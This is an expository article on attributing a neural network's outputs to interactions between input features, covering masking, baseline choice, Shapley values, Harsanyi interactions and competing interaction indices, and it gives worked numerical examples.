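# Attributing Interactions Between Input Features in Neural Networks, and the Cost of Enumerating Them

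## Masking inputs to find out what a network uses

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number that represents its share of that output. If a model turns down a loan application, for example, an attribution might give the applicant's debts a large negative number and her income a small positive one. Researchers use these methods mostly on neural networks, whose millions or billions of numerical weights nobody can interpret directly, to find errors and to check whether a model relies on the right information.

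Attribution by masking removes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. It works on any model that takes inputs and returns outputs, including models of protein sequences that cannot explain anything in words. A language model can be asked for its reasons, but Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPEX* that its answer is only another output, with the same weaknesses as the first. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 published methods based on removing parts of the input. It traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether a circumstance matters by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. Two of the 26 methods, LIME and SHAP, are very widely used. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and SHAP computes Shapley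 values, which come from game theory.

In their usual form, both methods return one number for each part of the input, which can mislead when the parts interact. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment classifier correctly rates as positive. Removing "never" turns the rating negative. Methods that score one word at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive numbers. A reader could conclude that the network treats "fails" as praise, and then mispredict its rating of another review that contains the word. The praise comes only from the two words together, which separate numbers for each word cannot express.

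### Units, masked samples and scores

An input unit is a part of the input that the analyst keeps or masks as a whole, and n is the number of units. The analyst chooses what counts as a unit. In the sentence about acting, the units are words and n is 6. For questions about several encyclopedia articles, Kang and colleagues used whole sentences. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, divided photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into an 8 by 8 grid, so each unit was a square of 4 by 4 pixels and n was 64. In a table of personal data, each column is a unit. Coarse units keep n small, but when the units are sentences, masking can't reveal a joint effect between two words in the same sentence.

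A baseline value is the value that takes the place of a unit to represent its absence. Write x_i for the actual value of unit i, b_i for its baseline value and S for the set of units to keep. The masked sample for S is then the input whose i-th unit is

x_i if i is in S, and b_i otherwise.

(In *SPEX*, S at first denotes the units to mask. Here it always denotes the units to keep.)

The analyst runs the network on each masked sample and reads a single number from the output, the score v(S), where S is the set of units that keep their original values. If N is the set of all units, v(N) is the score on the original input and v(∅) is the score when every unit has its baseline value. For a fixed input and fixed baseline values, the explanation depends on the network only through v, a function from sets of units to numbers. Each of the n units is either in S or not, so there are 2^n masked samples,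 which is 64 for the six-word sentence and more than 10^19 for the 64 squares of the photograph.

Which number to read off is a real choice. A classifier returns a probability p for each class, and a common score is the log-odds of the correct class,

v(S) = log [ p / (1 − p) ],

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the masked sample. The log-odds is zero when p is one half, and it has no upper or lower limit. The main reason for using it is that independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose that a classifier starts at even odds and that two unrelated clues each multiply the odds for the correct class by nine. The first clue to arrive lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and the second from 0.90 to about 0.99. Measured in probability, the second clue looks much weaker than the first, whichever of them comes second, and an analyst in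 search of joint effects would find one that is not there. In log-odds each clue adds the same amount, the logarithm of nine, or about 2.2.

*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) studies the weighted naive Bayes classifier, in which each feature makes a separate contribution to the log-odds. With two classes and a suitable reference distribution, these contributions equal the features' Shapley values up to a shift that is the same for every individual. Neural networks are not built this way, so for them using the log-odds is a sensible convention with no such guarantee.

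Attributions depend on whether the analyst explains the log-odds or the probability. According to *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), which studies linear models of probability, a feature's Shapley value for the log-odds depends only on that feature's mean, coefficient and value. For the probability, it also depends on the values of the other features, and its sign can differ from the log-odds case. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that the order of the most important features changes too. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* recommends explaining the probability when, for example, a lender wants to know what moved an estimated chance of default. Other analysts explain the model's loss, a measure of how far its prediction lies from the true answer. Attributions on different scales explain different quantities, so comparing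 their sizes makes little sense.

Generated text needs one more step, since a paragraph is not a number. Kang and colleagues follow an established practice. They first let the language model answer the full, unmasked prompt and store the answer. For each masked prompt they then compute how probable the model finds that same stored answer, and they take the negative log-perplexity as the score. If the answer consists of T tokens (words or pieces of words) y_1, …, y_T, this is the average log-probability per token:

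v(S) = (1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | masked prompt, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

A high score means the kept units are enough to make the original answer likely. A low score means that answer has become unlikely, but it doesn't show what the model would write instead. Some researchers let the model write a new answer to each masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original.

### The Shapley value

The 2^n scores given by v have to be condensed before a person can read them. The most popular summary is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and have to divide it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In feature attribution, the input units are the players and the score is what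 they earn.

The calculation starts with every unit masked. Put the units in some order and restore them one at a time, noting how much the score changes when unit i comes in. Repeat this for all n! possible orders and average the changes. The result is the Shapley value of unit i. Many orders have the same set S of units in front of i and so produce the same change, which allows a shorter formula:

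φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The units in S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining units in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after it. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins the units in S.

In a simple example of the formula, players 1 and 2 each own a right-hand glove, player 3 owns a left-hand glove, a pair is worth 1, and loose gloves are worth nothing. Player 3 completes a pair if he arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so his value is 4/6. Player 1 completes a pair only if he arrives second, right after player 3, which happens in one of the six orders. His value is therefore 1/6, and player 2's is the same. The three values add up to 1, the worth of the whole group.

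In general, the Shapley values of all units add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the scores for the original input and the completely masked one. Two units that have the same effect in every context receive equal values, a unit that never changes the score receives zero, and if a score is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Ren and colleagues cite the classical result that no other way of dividing the total meets all four conditions. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal. For long inputs, analysts sample orders at random instead of running through all of them. Ren and colleagues found that with more than 1,000 sampled orders, the average difference between repeated estimates of the same value was usually less than a tenth of its size.

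None of the four conditions preserves information about who worked with whom. In a second game without pairs, the three players contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 regardless of who else is present. Their Shapley values are the same as in the glove game, even though nobody in the glove game can earn anything alone and everybody in the second game can. The values are correct as averages over contexts, but an average is a poor way to find an effect that exists only in some contexts, so the methods in the rest of this subject also assign numbers to groups of units.

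### What absence means for a pixel or a word

In the glove game, an absent player stays home with his glove, and the others trade with what they have. Ren and colleagues point out that game theorists could therefore take the meaning of absence for granted, but people explaining a neural network cannot. A network for images of 28 by 28 pixels always takes 784 numbers, so an analyst who removes a pixel has to put another value in its place, and that value is itself an input. If the analyst covers part of the image with a black square, for example, the network may well have learned to respond to black squares. Cutting a word out of a sentence is possible, but it moves the remaining words together and often leaves something ungrammatical.

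One way to give a unit's absence a clear meaning is to train a separate model for every set of units, using data that contains only those units. An early Shapley-based method from 2009 did this. It requires 2^n models for n units, and Covert and colleagues point out that the predictions for smaller sets then do not come from the model the analyst wanted to explain. For a network that is already trained, the remaining option is to replace the values of the absent units.

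The simplest replacement for a masked unit is zero, which means black in many image formats. Alternatives include the unit's mean over the whole dataset or another neutral constant, such as grey. For images, some methods blur the masked region, which removes fine detail but keeps rough colour and brightness. Some language models have a special [MASK] token that marks a gap in the text during training, and Kang and colleagues replace each masked word with it. The last option is to sample replacement values from data, run the network on many of the resulting inputs and average the outputs. The values can come from arbitrary other examples, or only from examples that fit the units still in place. Restricting the samples to examples that fit is harder because it requires a model of how the units depend on one another.

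The choice of scale matters again when averaging over fillings. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability generally differs from the average of the log-odds. In its example, a model's log-odds is 0 for half of the fillings and 4 for the other half, so the average log-odds is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and about 0.98, their average is 0.74, and the log-odds of 0.74 is only about 1.05. Two analysts who use the same network, input and sampled values can therefore obtain scores that differ by a factor of nearly two.

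Covert and colleagues propose that, at minimum, any replacement should make the score for S depend only on the units in S. Zeros, means and [MASK] tokens meet this condition. Blurring does not, because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, and a large object such as a mountain remains recognisable. The condition is weak because it only ensures that the original information is removed. A black square meets it but still adds something new to the picture.

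Measuring joint effects poses two difficulties. The first is choosing the baseline value that replaces a masked unit. This choice affects v(S), and therefore every number computed from it. The second is that n units form 2^n groups, and a complete account of joint effects requires a number for each group, whereas single-unit attribution requires only n numbers. For inputs of ordinary length, the analyst therefore needs a way to find the groups that matter without checking them all. The two difficulties are connected, because a badly chosen baseline value can make one joint effect look like many.

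## Measuring what a group of inputs adds jointly

Suppose that two words together raise a network's score. To find out how much of the rise depends on having both of them, an analyst can subtract what each word adds alone. John Harsanyi used this kind of subtraction for groups of any size in 1963, in his work on cooperative games. Game theorists call the result the Harsanyi dividend, and Kang and colleagues note that the same numbers also go by the name of Möbius coefficients. For a group S of input units, the Harsanyi interaction is

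I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T).

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. It adds the score v(T) if T leaves out an even number of the members of S and subtracts it if T leaves out an odd number. Units outside S stay at their baseline values.

### From one unit to three

The alternating signs follow from a bookkeeping rule: the score on a masked sample should equal the sum of the interactions of all the groups it still contains. For the completely masked input, the rule gives I(∅) = v(∅), the starting score. (Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, first subtract the starting score from all the others, so their I(∅) is zero. The other interactions stay the same.) With one unit restored, the score consists of the starting score and the interaction of that unit, so

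I({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅).

With two units restored, the score also contains the interaction of the pair:

I({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

The starting score comes back with a plus sign because both single-unit scores include it, so subtracting them removes it once too often. For three units, the analyst subtracts the three pair interactions, the three single-unit interactions and the starting score from v({1, 2, 3}). After collecting terms, this leaves

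I({1, 2, 3}) = v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2}) − v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅).

The glove game, in which player 3 holds the left-hand glove, shows what the three-unit term can mean. Nobody earns anything alone, so the single-player interactions are zero. Players 1 and 3 can make a pair, and so can players 2 and 3, so each of these two groups has an interaction of 1. All three players together earn only 1, because there is only one left-hand glove. The two pair interactions add up to 2, so the interaction of all three must be −1. A negative interaction can therefore mean that two groups do the same job, which would otherwise be counted twice in the sum.

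An interaction behaves like a logical AND, since masking any member of S removes all of I(S) from the score. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li et al., 2021) illustrates this with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and that meaning disappears if any of the three is missing.

If unit i already has its baseline value, restoring it changes nothing, so v(T ∪ {i}) = v(T) for every T. These two scores have opposite signs in the formula for the interaction of any group that contains i, so they cancel and the interaction is zero.

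In one example, Ren, Gao and colleagues treated the labelled parts of three-dimensional motorbike models as units. In a network that recognises objects from such models, the light and front wheel usually had a positive interaction, while the front wheel, middle frame and back frame usually had a negative one.

### The interaction in "never fails"

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", let "never" and "fails" be the only two units and leave the other words in place. Suppose that the network's scores, as log-odds of a positive review, are these (the numbers are invented):

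| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −1.5 |
| both | +2 |

The interaction of "never" alone is −1 − 0 = −1, and that of "fails" alone is −1.5 − 0 = −1.5. For the pair, it is

2 − (−1) − (−1.5) + 0 = 4.5.

Each word is negative by itself, and the combination adds 4.5, which more than makes up for both.

Each word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "never" comes first, it changes the score from 0 to −1. If it comes second, it changes the score from −1.5 to 2, a rise of 3.5. The average of −1 and 3.5 is 1.25. For "fails", the average of −1.5 and 3 is 0.75. The two values add up to 2, as they should, but both are positive. A reader who sees only these values would expect "fails" without "never" to raise the score by 0.75, but it lowers the score by 1.5.

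A network that treats the two words as separate mild praise, worth 1.25 and 0.75, would produce the same Shapley values. Its interactions would be 1.25, 0.75 and 0, which would distinguish it from the other network.

### Why the interactions always add up

The bookkeeping rule behind the definition holds for every set S of kept units:

v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} I(T).

To prove it, we replace each I(T) with its definition and collect all copies of one score v(L), where L is a subset of S. One copy appears for every T that contains L and is contained in S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of units beyond those in L and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If S contains some unit j outside L, these sets T form pairs that differ only in whether they include j. The two copies in each pair have opposite signs and cancel. This leaves only v(S), which appears once, with a plus sign.

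Ren, Li and colleagues also prove that no other assignment of numbers to groups satisfies this identity for every S. This is because the rule uniquely determines each interaction in turn, starting from the empty set, as in the derivation of the formulas above.

The proof works for any 2^n numbers, even random ones, so it does not depend on the network or the baseline values. Suppose a second analyst fills the gaps in the sentence about acting with a different neutral word. She measures 0 with neither word kept and 1 with either word alone. The intact sentence still scores 2, since it contains no baseline values. Her interactions are 1 for each word and 0 for the pair, so she finds no joint effect where the first analyst found 4.5. Both analysts can reconstruct all four of their own scores exactly, so exact reconstruction does not show that the baseline values are right, or that the interactions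 reflect anything the network has learned.

This limits what some published comparisons can show. Ren, Li and colleagues measured how well different explanations predict a network's scores on masked samples, by adding up the values of all the groups still present. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the average squared error was 55.6 with Shapley values and 8.5 × 10^−12 with Harsanyi interactions. The second figure is rounding error, because the identity guarantees an exact match with any baseline. The comparison is also between n Shapley values and 2^n Harsanyi interactions. Testing how well a short list of interactions predicts the scores would be more informative, because the identity doesn't guarantee that a short list will predict them well.

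### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

Harsanyi interactions also give a simpler formula for the Shapley value:

φ_i = Σ_{S ∋ i} I(S) / |S|.

The sum runs over all groups that contain unit i, and each group's interaction is split equally among its members. Ren, Li and colleagues credit this result to Harsanyi.

The proof uses the identity from the last section, which expresses v as a sum of simple games, one for each group T. In the game for T, the score is I(T) if all members of T are present and zero otherwise. Since the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, it is enough to look at one such game. When the units arrive in random order, the score changes by I(T) when the last member of T arrives. Every member of T is equally likely to be last, so each receives I(T)/|T| on average.

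In the example, "never" receives its own −1 plus half of the 4.5 interaction, for a total of 1.25. In the glove game, player 3 receives half of each pair interaction and a third of the three-way interaction of −1, or 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Player 1 receives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Counting orders gave the same values.

### Other ways to score a group

For all but the shortest inputs, a complete list of Harsanyi interactions is too long to read. Another problem is that the interaction of two words in a long paragraph depends on four masked samples that each keep at most two of the original words and look nothing like the text the network was trained on. Other indices average over less heavily masked samples, assign values only to groups of up to k units, or do both.

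They all rely on the joint effect of S in a context T, where T is a set of other units that stay in place:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} v(T ∪ L).

If T is empty, this is the Harsanyi interaction I(S). Otherwise, it equals the sum of I(S ∪ R) over all subsets R of T, so it includes the interactions of larger groups that contain S. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the main indices as different ways of distributing the interactions of larger groups to smaller ones.

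The Shapley interaction index is the average joint effect of S, given the units that come before it, when S is treated as a single unit and placed in a random order with the rest. A larger group T that contains S contributes I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1) to the index. For single units, the index is the Shapley value. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999.

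*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines values for groups of up to k units that add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total change in score. For a group smaller than k, the value is its Harsanyi interaction. For a group of exactly k units, the value is its Harsanyi interaction plus a share of every larger interaction that contains it. The interaction of a larger group T with t members is divided equally among the t! / [k! (t − k)!] groups of k units inside T.

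Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, started from prediction instead. They look for values E(T), one for each group of at most k units, that come as close as possible to reproducing the scores of all masked samples. Formally, they minimise

Σ_S μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ k} E(T) ]²,

under the condition that the scores for the complete input and the completely masked one come out exactly right. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where s is the number of units in S and C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets therefore count most. With k = 1, the solution is the set of Shapley values.

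A function from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows how the indices differ. Each of three units adds 1 to the score, and the three together add a further amount c:

v = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c · x_1 x_2 x_3,

where x_i is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is masked. The formulas above give these values:

| Index | Each unit | Each pair | All three | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi interaction | 1 | 0 | c | joint effect with all other units masked |
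| Shapley interaction index | 1 + c/3 | c/2 | c | average joint effect over many contexts |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 1 | c/3 | none | share of the total change in score |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 1 − c/6 | c/2 | none | weight in the best prediction from units and pairs |

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index because its pair values add up to 3c/2. They expected c to be divided equally among the three pairs, as in their own index. For an AND of n units worth 1 in total, the Shapley pair values add up to n/2. These sums are a good reason not to read the values as shares of the total, but the index measures an average effect, which doesn't have to add up to any particular number. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), whether the values of single units or those of all groups should add up to the total depends on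 the use.

The paper also considers a corrected version of the Shapley interaction index, which subtracts half of each pair's value from the value of each of its two members. The corrected values add up to the total effect of the three units, but the single-unit values become negative when c is large, even though each unit alone adds 1. (The paper gives these values as 1 − c/3, but its own formula leads to 1 − c/6.) Faith-Shap produces the same values for this function, so the same objection applies. With c = 12, every unit has a value of −1. However, Faith-Shap's predictions for the six partly masked samples have half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor's. Neither method predicts them exactly, because values for units and pairs cannot reproduce a true three-way effect.

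The indices disagree more sharply on a majority vote among three units, where the score is 1 if at least two units are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a Harsanyi interaction of 1, and all three units together have −2. With k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each unit 0, while Faith-Shap gives each unit 1/3 and each pair 0. The Shapley interaction index is also 0 for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the joint effect of two units is +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, which averages to zero. Averaging over contexts can hide the structure of pairs, just as it hides the structure of single words.

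All these disagreements come from interactions among more than k units. Without such interactions, Faith-Shap reproduces every score exactly, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes, and its values are the Harsanyi interactions. The same holds for Shapley-Taylor. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) claims more broadly that a pair's value in these two indices depends only on the pair's own Harsanyi interaction. For k = 2 this conflicts with the original definitions. In the example with c, each pair has a Harsanyi interaction of 0, but its value is c/3 in one index and c/2 in the other. The Faith-Shap formula in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) includes the interactions of larger groups as well.

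No index is the only correct extension of the Shapley value. For single units, the four conditions of Shapley's theorem leave one solution, but Tsai and colleagues note that their natural counterparts for groups leave many, so every proposal adds a further requirement. The Shapley interaction index adds a rule that derives the values of larger groups from those of smaller ones, and its values need not sum to the total. Shapley-Taylor keeps larger interactions out of the values for groups below size k. Faith-Shap requires the best weighted fit, which Tsai and colleagues consider more natural than the other two rules. Their preference is reasonable for someone who wants to predict scores, but it doesn't make Faith-Shap the only correct choice. New indices continue to appear, such as the Intersection Shapley value in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional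 Games* (2025), which adds up all interactions that contain a group, after dividing each interaction by its number of members.

On real text, these indices find combinations like "never fails". Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap with k = 2 to the language model BERT, which they had trained to judge film reviews from their first two sentences. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but the pair had a value of +0.818. In another review, "only" and "good" were each positive but had a joint value of −0.375.

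Some interactions have less to do with grammar. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to a different sentiment classifier and found a strong interaction between "A" and "crisp" at the beginning of a review, which accounted for 0.48 of the total change in score. "A" had almost no effect by itself. They suggest that the classifier gives "crisp" more weight when it opens a review.

### Tests on functions with known groups

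For a real network, nobody knows the true groups in advance. Ren, Li and colleagues therefore turned to functions whose groups are known. The Add-Mul dataset contains sums of products such as

y = x_1 x_3 + x_3 x_4 x_5 + x_4 x_6,

where each input is 0 or 1. When all inputs are 1, the true groups are {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}. For a function with m true groups, they picked the m groups with the largest absolute values under each index. They then divided the number of groups on both lists by the number on at least one of them, so that 1.00 means a perfect match. They repeated the test on a second collection of functions, and on two kinds of neural network that they had trained to imitate functions built from ANDs and ORs.

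| Test set | Harsanyi interaction | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-Mul functions | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Second set of functions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Five-layer network with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

With k = 2, Shapley-Taylor assigns no value to {3, 4, 5} and gives 1/3 to each of the three pairs inside that group. Even if it ranks the other two groups first, its third choice must be wrong, so its list and the true list share two of four distinct groups, for a score of 0.50. The Shapley interaction index can misrank groups that overlap. In x_1 x_2 x_3 + x_1 x_2 x_4 + x_1 x_2 x_5, the pair {1, 2} receives 1/2 from each product, and its total of 1.5 ranks it above the three true groups, which receive 1 each.

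The Harsanyi interaction's perfect score on Add-Mul is weak evidence about how it performs on real networks. A product of inputs that are 0 or 1 is an AND. If 0 stands for absence, each product in the formula is one Harsanyi interaction and there are no others, so any program that computes Harsanyi interactions correctly would score 1.00. The results for the trained networks are more informative, because training could have produced a function other than the intended one. The Harsanyi interaction was still ahead on those networks, but the Shapley interaction index came within about 0.10 of it. Nobody appears to have repeated the test independently in 2025 or 2026; the recent papers on these indices deal mostly with formulas and faster computation.

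A different choice of functions could well have favoured another index. Tsai and colleagues describe a job that requires at least two people from a team of eleven, so one person alone produces nothing. A group of s people, where s is at least 2, produces s units of work, minus 0.1 for every pair because some pairs cooperate badly. With k = 2, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if working together helped.

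The Harsanyi interactions for this job are exact, as always, but hard to use. Every pair has an interaction of 1.9, every group of three has −3, every group of four has +4, and so on up to −11 for the whole team, so 2,036 groups have a non-zero interaction. Almost all of these interactions exist only because of the single exception for people working alone, which the definition corrects for again at every larger group size. Harsanyi interactions are built up from the empty set, and a person working alone is one step away from it. In a network, an oddity in the response to almost completely masked inputs can therefore affect the interactions of groups of every size.

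## How a wrong baseline value creates false interactions

A bad choice of baseline values creates extra Harsanyi interactions. It causes no error in their sum, because Harsanyi interactions reproduce a network's scores exactly with any baseline values. Ren and colleagues explain why the extra interactions appear, using a function built to have only one interaction, and then try to measure how serious the problem is in image classifiers.

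### How one product turns into many interactions

The function multiplies one factor for each unit in a group S:

f(x) = w · Π_{j∈S} (x_j − d_j).

Here w is a constant and d_j is the value of unit j that makes its factor zero. If any unit in S takes the value d_j, the product is zero, so d_j switches the pattern off. With these values as baselines, the score is zero for every sample that masks any unit in S, and the only non-zero interaction is I(S) = f(x).

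Now suppose that the analyst uses other baseline values b_j. Each factor splits into two parts:

x_j − d_j = (x_j − b_j) + (b_j − d_j).

Masking unit j removes the first part and leaves the second. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every subset T of S:

I(T) = w · Π_{j∈T} (x_j − b_j) · Π_{j∈S∖T} (b_j − d_j).

These terms are the Harsanyi interactions. Masking unit j makes every term with the factor (x_j − b_j) zero. The score of a masked sample is therefore the sum of the terms for groups with no masked units. Only Harsanyi interactions add up to the score in this way for every masked sample.

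If the baseline of unit j is correct, b_j − d_j is zero, and so is the interaction of every group that leaves j out. A group with a non-zero interaction must therefore include every unit with a correct baseline, and it can include any of the m units with wrong ones. So at most 2^m interactions are non-zero. There can be fewer, because x_j − b_j is also zero when a unit's actual value equals its baseline.

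If S has s units, a group of order k contains the s − m units with correct baselines and k − s + m of the others. The number of interactions of order k is therefore C(m, k − s + m), the number of ways to choose k − s + m units out of m. For a pattern of five units, this gives:

| Wrong baselines | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
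| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 32 |

Only one interaction in each row belongs to the true group. The rest are false, and all of them have a lower order.

One function Ren and colleagues tested is the product x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 x_5, with every input equal to 1. The correct baselines are 0, which give a single interaction of 1 among all five inputs. If every baseline is 0.5 instead, each factor splits into a baseline of 0.5 and a difference of 0.5, so all 32 groups receive an interaction of 1/32 and none stands out. The Shapley values barely change, from 0.2 per input to about 0.194, so a baseline that is good enough for attributing a score to single inputs can still be useless for finding groups.

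The 2^m result for a single product extends to sums of products, because the interactions of a sum are the sums of the interactions of its terms. Each product creates its own set of false interactions, and where two sets overlap, their values add up or cancel. A trained network is not a single product, however, and the result is not a theorem about networks in general.

### A two-unit example

Ren and colleagues work through the function f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the input x_p = 3, x_q = 4, where both factors are 1 and the score is w. The baselines 2 and 3 switch the pattern off. With baselines of 1 for both units, the completely masked input scores w(1 − 2)(1 − 3) = 2w. Restoring only p changes the score to −2w, and restoring only q changes it to −w. The two sets of baselines lead to these explanations:

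| | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I(∅) | 0 | 2w |
| I({p}) | 0 | −4w |
| I({q}) | 0 | −3w |
| I({p, q}) | w | 6w |
| Shapley value of p | w/2 | −w |
| Shapley value of q | w/2 | 0 |

The interactions add up to w in both columns. In the second, the true interaction is six times too large, and the false ones cancel the excess.

The Shapley values in the second column, −w and 0, correctly divide the fall in score from 2w at the input (1, 1) to w at the input (3, 4). Ren and colleagues call them incorrect, but the values mislead only an analyst who takes (1, 1) to mean that both units are absent, when the pattern is in fact twice as strong there as in the original input.

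### What the usual replacements leave in and what they add

A wrong baseline value can fail to remove an effect, or it can add a new one. Ren and colleagues illustrate both with a bird's head, which a network recognises from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If the analyst only blurs the forehead, part of the three parts' combined effect remains, and the formula assigns it to the eyes and beak. If the analyst paints all three parts black, the black areas may form a line that the network responds to.

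An added effect can also spread over many groups. Suppose that the black line changes the score by c, but only when all three parts are black. Let a_1, a_2 and a_3 be 1 for the parts that the analyst keeps and 0 for the others. The effect is then

c(1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)(1 − a_3),

and multiplying it out gives eight terms, one for every group of the three parts, including the empty one. Every interaction has size c, with a plus sign for groups of even order and a minus sign for the others. In the original image, where there is no black line, they cancel.

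Setting masked units to zero takes the least compute, since each masked sample needs only one run of the network. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes it as standard practice. Zeroing adds black patches to images, and it cannot detect the influence of a unit whose value is already zero. For example, when a digit is white on a black background, the gap on the left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, but masking that gap with black changes nothing. One remedy the paper discusses is a baseline as far as possible from the actual input.

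In tabular data, the meaning of zero depends on how someone coded the column. If a linear model codes men as 0 and women as 1, a zero baseline always gives gender an attribution of zero for men. Reversing the code gives gender an attribution of zero for women instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that attributions don't depend on the coding if the baseline is the mean. It also warns that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist.

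Using the mean as the baseline takes no more computation than using zero, and the two are the same if the analyst has standardised every column to an average of zero. In images, mean values appear as grey patches, which can form new edges. In a column of zeros and ones, the mean is a value that no real case has. A mean baseline also gives credit to absent features. In one of Ren and colleagues' test functions, the term −4.52 x_8 contributes nothing because x_8 is 0, but the mean baseline gives x_8 a Shapley value of 2.26, which they count as an error. Such credit is sensible, though, for a borrower who wants to know how she differs from the average applicant, because having no debts is a reason for a better score.

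Blurring also needs only one run per masked sample, but it leaves coarse shapes and colours in place. In the product formula, a blurred value lies between the actual value x_j and the value d_j that switches the pattern off. The closer it is to x_j, the more of the joint effect passes to groups that do not contain j.

In marginal sampling, the analyst takes replacement values from arbitrary other examples and averages the scores. Each masked sample needs many runs, and many of the inputs are impossible combinations, such as half of one handwritten digit spliced onto half of another. If the analyst draws the values of different units independently, a product gets the same average score as it would with mean baselines, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. In that case, the extra runs do not remove the false interactions.

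Ren and colleagues report a much worse failure of marginal sampling, but their numbers are doubtful. One of their functions contains the term −4.23 x_7, with x_7 = 1, and x_7 appears in no other term. They report a Shapley value of −0.010 for x_7 and take it as evidence that sampled baselines are unreliable. Because x_7 appears only in this term, its Shapley value must equal the term's change from its baseline value. With the average of 0.7 that their appendix gives for the inputs, that change is −4.23 × (1 − 0.7), or about −1.27. Their values for the function's other stand-alone terms are also too small by a factor of about 130, so a scaling error is more likely than a defect of the method.

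Conditional sampling replaces the removed features only with values that fit the remaining ones, so the completed inputs look like real data. Drawing such values requires a good model of that data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2021) found no existing method that was both general and accurate enough, and developed two new ones, one of which trains a generative model to fill in the removed features.

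Conditional sampling also fails to remove all the information in the missing units, because the remaining units help to predict them. Suppose columns 1 and 2 of a table always hold the same value, either 1 or −1 with equal frequency, and a network's score is x_1. For the input (1, 1), the average score is 0 with both columns missing and 1 with both kept. Keeping only column 1 gives 1, and so does keeping only column 2, because every filling that fits has x_1 = 1. The interactions are therefore 1 for each column and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the pair. The score doesn't depend on column 2, but the explanation contains a joint effect as large in magnitude as the score. With a baseline of zero, the only nonzero interaction would be that of column 1.

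### Masked scans and masked text

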